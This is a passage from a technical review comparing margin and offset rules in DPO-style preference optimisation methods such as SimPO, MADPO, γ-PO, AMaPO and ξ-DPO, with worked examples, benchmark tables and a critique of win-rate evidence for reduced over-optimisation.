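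SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. These gains do not measure the effect of the offset, because SimPO also changes the reward and removes the reference policy.

The best offset may depend on the data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs of similar responses (low-gap) and on pairs of clearly different ones (high-gap). GPT-4 judged the results:

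| Data | β | δ = 6 | δ = 3 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that low-gap data need a small offset. But β differs between the rows, so an offset of δ = 6 corresponds to a difference of 3 in average log-probability on the low-gap data and only 0.6 on the high-gap data. Some of the collapse on the low-gap data at δ = 6 may come from having to reach this much larger difference.

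### Margins from an outside score

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) let the offset vary in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. In the form that Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, give for this method, δ is the difference between two reward-model scores. The information is the same as in reward-difference regression, but the loss uses it differently. Suppose training has brought two pairs to βh = 1, and their reward gaps are 0.2 and 3. The slopes with respect to βh are then:

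| Loss | Gap 0.2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Offset DPO | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Regression | +1.6 | −4 |

Regression lowers the first pair's margin, which is already above target. Offset DPO keeps raising that margin, but more slowly than the second pair's.

With unlimited labels, adding an offset equal to the reward gap would count the gap twice, because the labels already reflect it. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of g, and the offset keeps its sign when a label contradicts the scores. The loss is then DPO's with βh − g in place of βh, so its minimum is at βh − g = g, or βh = 2g. Ordinary DPO would reach the same policy with half the β. The offset can therefore change the balance between pairs only when labels are scarce, as they usually are.

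Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses the reward gap to weight pairs instead. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

w = σ(c · g)/σ(g),

where g is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The coefficient c is above 1 for near-ties, equals 1 when the size of the gap reaches a threshold, and falls towards a minimum for larger gaps. If the reward model contradicts the label by at least the threshold, the weight is 1.

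The weights change the apparent share of labels that favour y1. With a gap of g, that share should be σ(g), and multiplying it by w gives σ(cg), the share expected with a gap of cg. For example, let c = 2/(1 + e^(|g| − 2)), which sets the threshold at 2. For a pair with a gap of 0.5, c is 1.64. Labels that agree with the reward model get a weight of 1.11, and labels that disagree get 0.81. This raises the best margin from 0.5 to 0.82.

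Rho states that the best margin is cg for every pair, but the proof covers only gaps below the threshold. For larger gaps, the labels that contradict the reward model keep their full weight, and the best margin becomes log[σ(cg)/σ(−g)]. With a gap of 4, cg is 0.95, but the best margin is 3.69. Since σ(cg) is at least one half, the best margin for these pairs is at most log 2, or about 0.69, below the gap. So MADPO raises the margins of near-ties but barely lowers those of the other pairs. With one label per pair, the best margin is infinite whatever the weight.

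Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash compare outputs on 1,000 test posts. MADPO's lead, in wins minus losses, depended on the sampling temperature:

- over DPO, 31 to 35 percentage points
- over IPO, 65 to 68 points
- over β-DPO, which raises β for batches with large current margins, 2 to 11 points.

Nearly all of the gain came from pushing harder on near-ties. Against the initial model, a version with only this amplification led by 80 to 83 points, one with only the damping by 48 to 52, and DPO by 42 to 45. This counts against the earlier argument for dynamic targets, that near-ties should have small margins. Amplification may help because the reward model identifies the better response in close pairs more reliably than a single label does, or because amplification moves the policy further from the reference. Rho tuned DPO's β between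 0.01 and 0.1, which gave DPO some room to move as far, but the results do not include KL distances.

Rho also reversed the labels of pairs with large reward gaps, so that these reversed pairs made up 30% of the training data. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the rule that sets the weight to 1, but stayed close to DPO's with it. This test examined training stability and did not measure the quality of the resulting summaries.

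### Margins from the policy itself

To avoid needing a separate reward model, two methods from 2025 set the offset from the policy's own current margin, but they adjust it in opposite directions.

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the Sun who led the NVIDIA experiments) raise the offset on pairs that the policy already separates well and lower it on the rest. They reason that a small margin suggests an ambiguous pair, whose label may be wrong. At each step, their method, γ-PO, chooses offsets that make the batch's loss small, with a penalty for unequal offsets. Lowering an offset reduces the loss most on pairs with small margins, so those pairs get the smallest offsets.

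The adjustment can be mild. Suppose a simplified batch has two pairs whose current margins are 3 and 0 and whose offsets must add up to 2. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the offsets change from 1 each to 1.26 and 0.74. The slope changes from −0.12 to −0.15 for the well-separated pair and from −0.73 to −0.68 for the uncertain pair, which still has more than four times as much influence.

γ-PO can reinforce the policy's mistakes. When the policy misranks a correctly labelled pair, it needs a stronger push, but γ-PO reduces the offset because the margin is small. When the policy has already memorised a wrong label, γ-PO increases the offset.

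In the noise test by Sun and colleagues, γ-PO did better than plain SimPO but was not less sensitive to noise. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct after flipping some of the labels at random and averaged three scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Flipped labels | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

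When the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 20%, SimPO lost 3.8 points and γ-PO lost 4.3. At 20%, SimPO combined with β-DPO also beat γ-PO on both AlpacaEval measures, although γ-PO still had the best average because of its Arena-Hard score. With DPO instead of SimPO as the base method, β-DPO averaged 42.9 on Llama 3 8B and γ-PO averaged 42.0.

AMaPO takes the opposite view of a small margin. Deng and colleagues argue that training wastes effort on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and neglects the ones it gets wrong. Let m be a pair's current margin, as SimPO measures it, and let μ and s be the average and standard deviation of m in the batch. They compute

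u = max(μ · (μ − m)/s, 0)

and set the offset to β · e^u if u is positive and to zero otherwise. With β = 3, μ = 1 and s = 1, four pairs would have these offsets:

| Current margin | Offset | Slope with offset | Slope without offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | −0.92 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 8.2 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The offset jumps from 0 to at least β when the margin falls below the batch average, so in this example pairs below the average get nearly the greatest possible weight, whether they are slightly or badly misranked. If a pair is below the average because its label is wrong, AMaPO pushes the model hardest towards the wrong answer.

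The formula also works as intended only if the average margin, μ, is positive. If μ is negative, the sign of u reverses, and the large offsets go to the pairs the policy ranks best. This could happen early in training. Fan and colleagues found that the initial policy's median margin was about zero on all four of their datasets, so some batches could easily have a negative average.

AMaPO improved ranking accuracy in most tests. On RM-Bench, which tests whether models can detect subtle differences in quality, AMaPO trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B ranked 58.6% of pairs correctly, compared with SimPO's 56.9%. But on the hardest pairs, where the better answer has the worse style, AMaPO scored lower than SimPO with Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 15.9% against 17.8%. Deng and colleagues describe AMaPO as a cure for overfitting, by which they mean wasted effort on pairs already ranked correctly,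 a different problem from over-optimisation. They test for it by measuring ranking accuracy on new prompts and responses.

Their ablation results are also mixed. On the base model, removing any component lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, three of the four reduced versions beat the full method's 46.1%. The best of them, at 48.6%, lacked the rule that sets the offset to zero for well-ranked pairs, although the full method scored higher on MT-Bench.

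A small margin can result from an error in the policy or in the label, and the margin alone doesn't show which. γ-PO in effect treats small margins as label errors and AMaPO treats them as policy errors, yet both beat SimPO on most benchmark scores. Because their rules are opposite, they can't both be succeeding for the reasons given unless the cause of small margins happens to differ between the experiments.

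### A ratio instead of a difference

ξ-DPO replaces the difference between two average log-probabilities with a ratio:

ρ = [a(y1) − a(y2)]/|a(y1) + a(y2)|.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so ρ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both log-probabilities by the same β would leave ρ unchanged, so ξ-DPO doesn't need β, which SimPO users have to tune. The loss is (ξ − ρ)² when ρ is below ξ and close to zero when ρ is above it. ξ-DPO therefore has a finite target, unlike the offset methods.

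Suppose the average log-probabilities are −1.0 and −1.5 on one pair and −0.2 and −0.3 on another. The first difference is five times as large, but both ratios are 0.2. With ξ = 0.35, the target for the difference is 0.875 on the first pair and 0.175 on the second. So a single ξ gives targets that vary between pairs and shift during training as the probabilities change. To reach ξ = 0.35, the absolute value of the rejected response's average log-probability must be 2.08 times that of the preferred one. For ξ = 0.9, the factor is 19.

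Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the ratios that the initial policy gives to the training pairs. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model built the dataset and the 99.9th if a weaker one did, because they expect a weaker model to supply pairs with larger differences. Small changes to these percentiles made little difference, but using the percentile meant for the other category greatly reduced performance. On a Llama 3 8B dataset that should have used the 95th percentile, using the 99.9th reduced the length-corrected win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the initial model's 24.0%, and the policy began to repeat itself.

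Reducing large margins was nearly as harmful. With an ordinary squared error, which reduces ratios above ξ as IPO reduces margins above its target, the win rate was 21.7%. This seems to conflict with Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where IPO declined less than SLiC, which does not reduce large margins. Different starting points may explain this. IPO measures every margin relative to the reference policy, so all pairs start at zero. Without a reference policy, some pairs start with ratios well above ξ, and the squared error reduces those ratios before the policy has learned anything.

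The preferred responses also became more probable under ξ-DPO. Under AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant whose offset grows with the policy's current βh, both responses became less probable. A finite target on a ratio does not guarantee that preferred responses become more probable, because both log-probabilities can double, making both responses less probable, without changing the ratio.

One test did not depend on a language model's judgement. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries and checked whether each query returned the right result. The new margin made almost no difference on this test. The model answered 69.0% of the questions correctly when trained with ξ-DPO and 68.7% when trained with SimPO, both far above the initial 51.0%.

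### Moving the labels or the reference

Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL changes the labels instead of the margin rule. Its dynamic labels weaken the gradient from labels that the data support poorly, which is meant to keep POWER from discarding a good response because of one misleading label.

In a simplified version, each label l starts at 1 and moves some way towards q = σ(βh₀) after each step, where βh₀ here stands for whatever margin the loss uses. The slope of the logistic loss is q − l, which shrinks as l and q approach each other, so training on that pair stops at a finite margin. That margin depends on how fast l and q each move, and q moves faster when many pairs in the dataset push the policy the same way.

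For example, suppose the initial policy gives a probability q of 27% that the labelled winner is better, a margin of −1. The final margin is −1 + K · (1 − l), where K is the speed of the policy divided by the speed of the label. If the comparison appears once, K might be 0.1, and q ends at 28%. If it appears a thousand times with the same label, K is 100, and q ends at 96%. An isolated label therefore has little effect even when it is correct, so the rule preserves the initial policy's judgments about rare responses, including its mistakes.

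Gorbatovski and colleagues change the reference policy instead. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces their trust-region versions of DPO and IPO, which either copy the current policy into the reference at regular intervals or move the reference a little towards the policy at every step. Unlike REBEL, these methods update the reference while training on a stored dataset of labelled pairs.

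With τ = 0.05, IPO's target is h = 1/(2τ) = 10. If the policy reaches this target and is then copied into the reference, h returns to zero and the same pair again has a target of 10. The total margin grows with every round, as in REBEL. After three rounds it is 30, which ordinary IPO would reach with τ at about 0.017. In the DPO version, each copy restores the initial slope of the loss on pairs that had almost stopped contributing.

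Gorbatovski and colleagues report less over-optimisation with trust-region training, although this arithmetic suggests more. They examined quality together with distance from the initial policy and found that trust-region training kept performance high even after the policy had moved far. This is the right comparison, because a method that merely moved the policy less would show no advantage at equal distance. Something besides the total margin on the training pairs evidently matters, as the earlier examples of probability shifting to unseen responses also suggest.

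### Higher win rates and over-optimisation

Most of the other evidence is benchmark win rates. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the studies of γ-PO, AMaPO and ξ-DPO. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were trained on answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The γ-PO rows show that method applied to SimPO. ξ-DPO has two Llama 3 Instruct rows, and a stronger reward model chose the pairs for the second.

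| New method | Model | IPO | DPO | SimPO | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | Llama 3 Instruct | 38.3% | 46.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| γ-PO | Mistral Instruct | 24.0% | 22.5% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| γ-PO | Gemma 2 Instruct | 61.3% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| γ-PO | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 25.1% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 39.0% |
| AMaPO | Llama 3 Base | 14.4% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| AMaPO | Llama 3 Instruct | 35.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
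| AMaPO | Mistral Base | 11.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| AMaPO | Mistral Instruct | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% |
| ξ-DPO | Llama 3 Instruct | 35.9% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| ξ-DPO | Mistral Instruct | 22.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| ξ-DPO | Llama 3 Instruct, second dataset | 40.6% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| ξ-DPO | Gemma 2 Instruct | 62.6% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

The new method beats SimPO in every row, by 1.1 to 5.7 points. The smallest gains are within the margin of error, since Sun and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.4 points for their raw win rates. The paper's headline percentages are relative, so its "6.5%" gain on Mistral is a rise from 29.3% to 31.2%. AlphaDPO, which is not in the table, beat AMaPO by 0.5 points on Llama 3 Instruct and ξ-DPO by 1.2 points on the second Llama 3 dataset. The rows are not all independent tests, because the baseline scores in the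 AMaPO rows for Mistral are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024.

Even a large and reliable gain would not show that over-optimisation had fallen. Each number in the table is the score of one trained policy, so we cannot tell from it whether further training would lower the score. Suppose method A's win rate peaks at 50% and then drops to 20% with more training, while method B's peaks at 45% and stays there. If each study reports the best settings it found, A looks better, but a developer who could not tell when to stop training would be safer with B.

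The judge may also share biases with the source of the preference labels. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 results. A reward model chose the preferred responses for the Instruct models, and GPT-4's ratings determined them for the two Base models. If the judge and the label source overrate the same style, a policy that exploits this error will win more comparisons. Correcting for length removes one such error, but others may remain. Random label flips, as in the γ-PO test, do not reproduce this problem because they do not consistently favor any style.

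IPO has a lower win rate than DPO in ten of the twelve rows, but in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments its win rate declined less than DPO's as the KL distance grew. IPO may have lower win rates because a constant target suits these datasets badly or because its policies stayed closer to the initial model, and the win rates alone are not enough to tell which.
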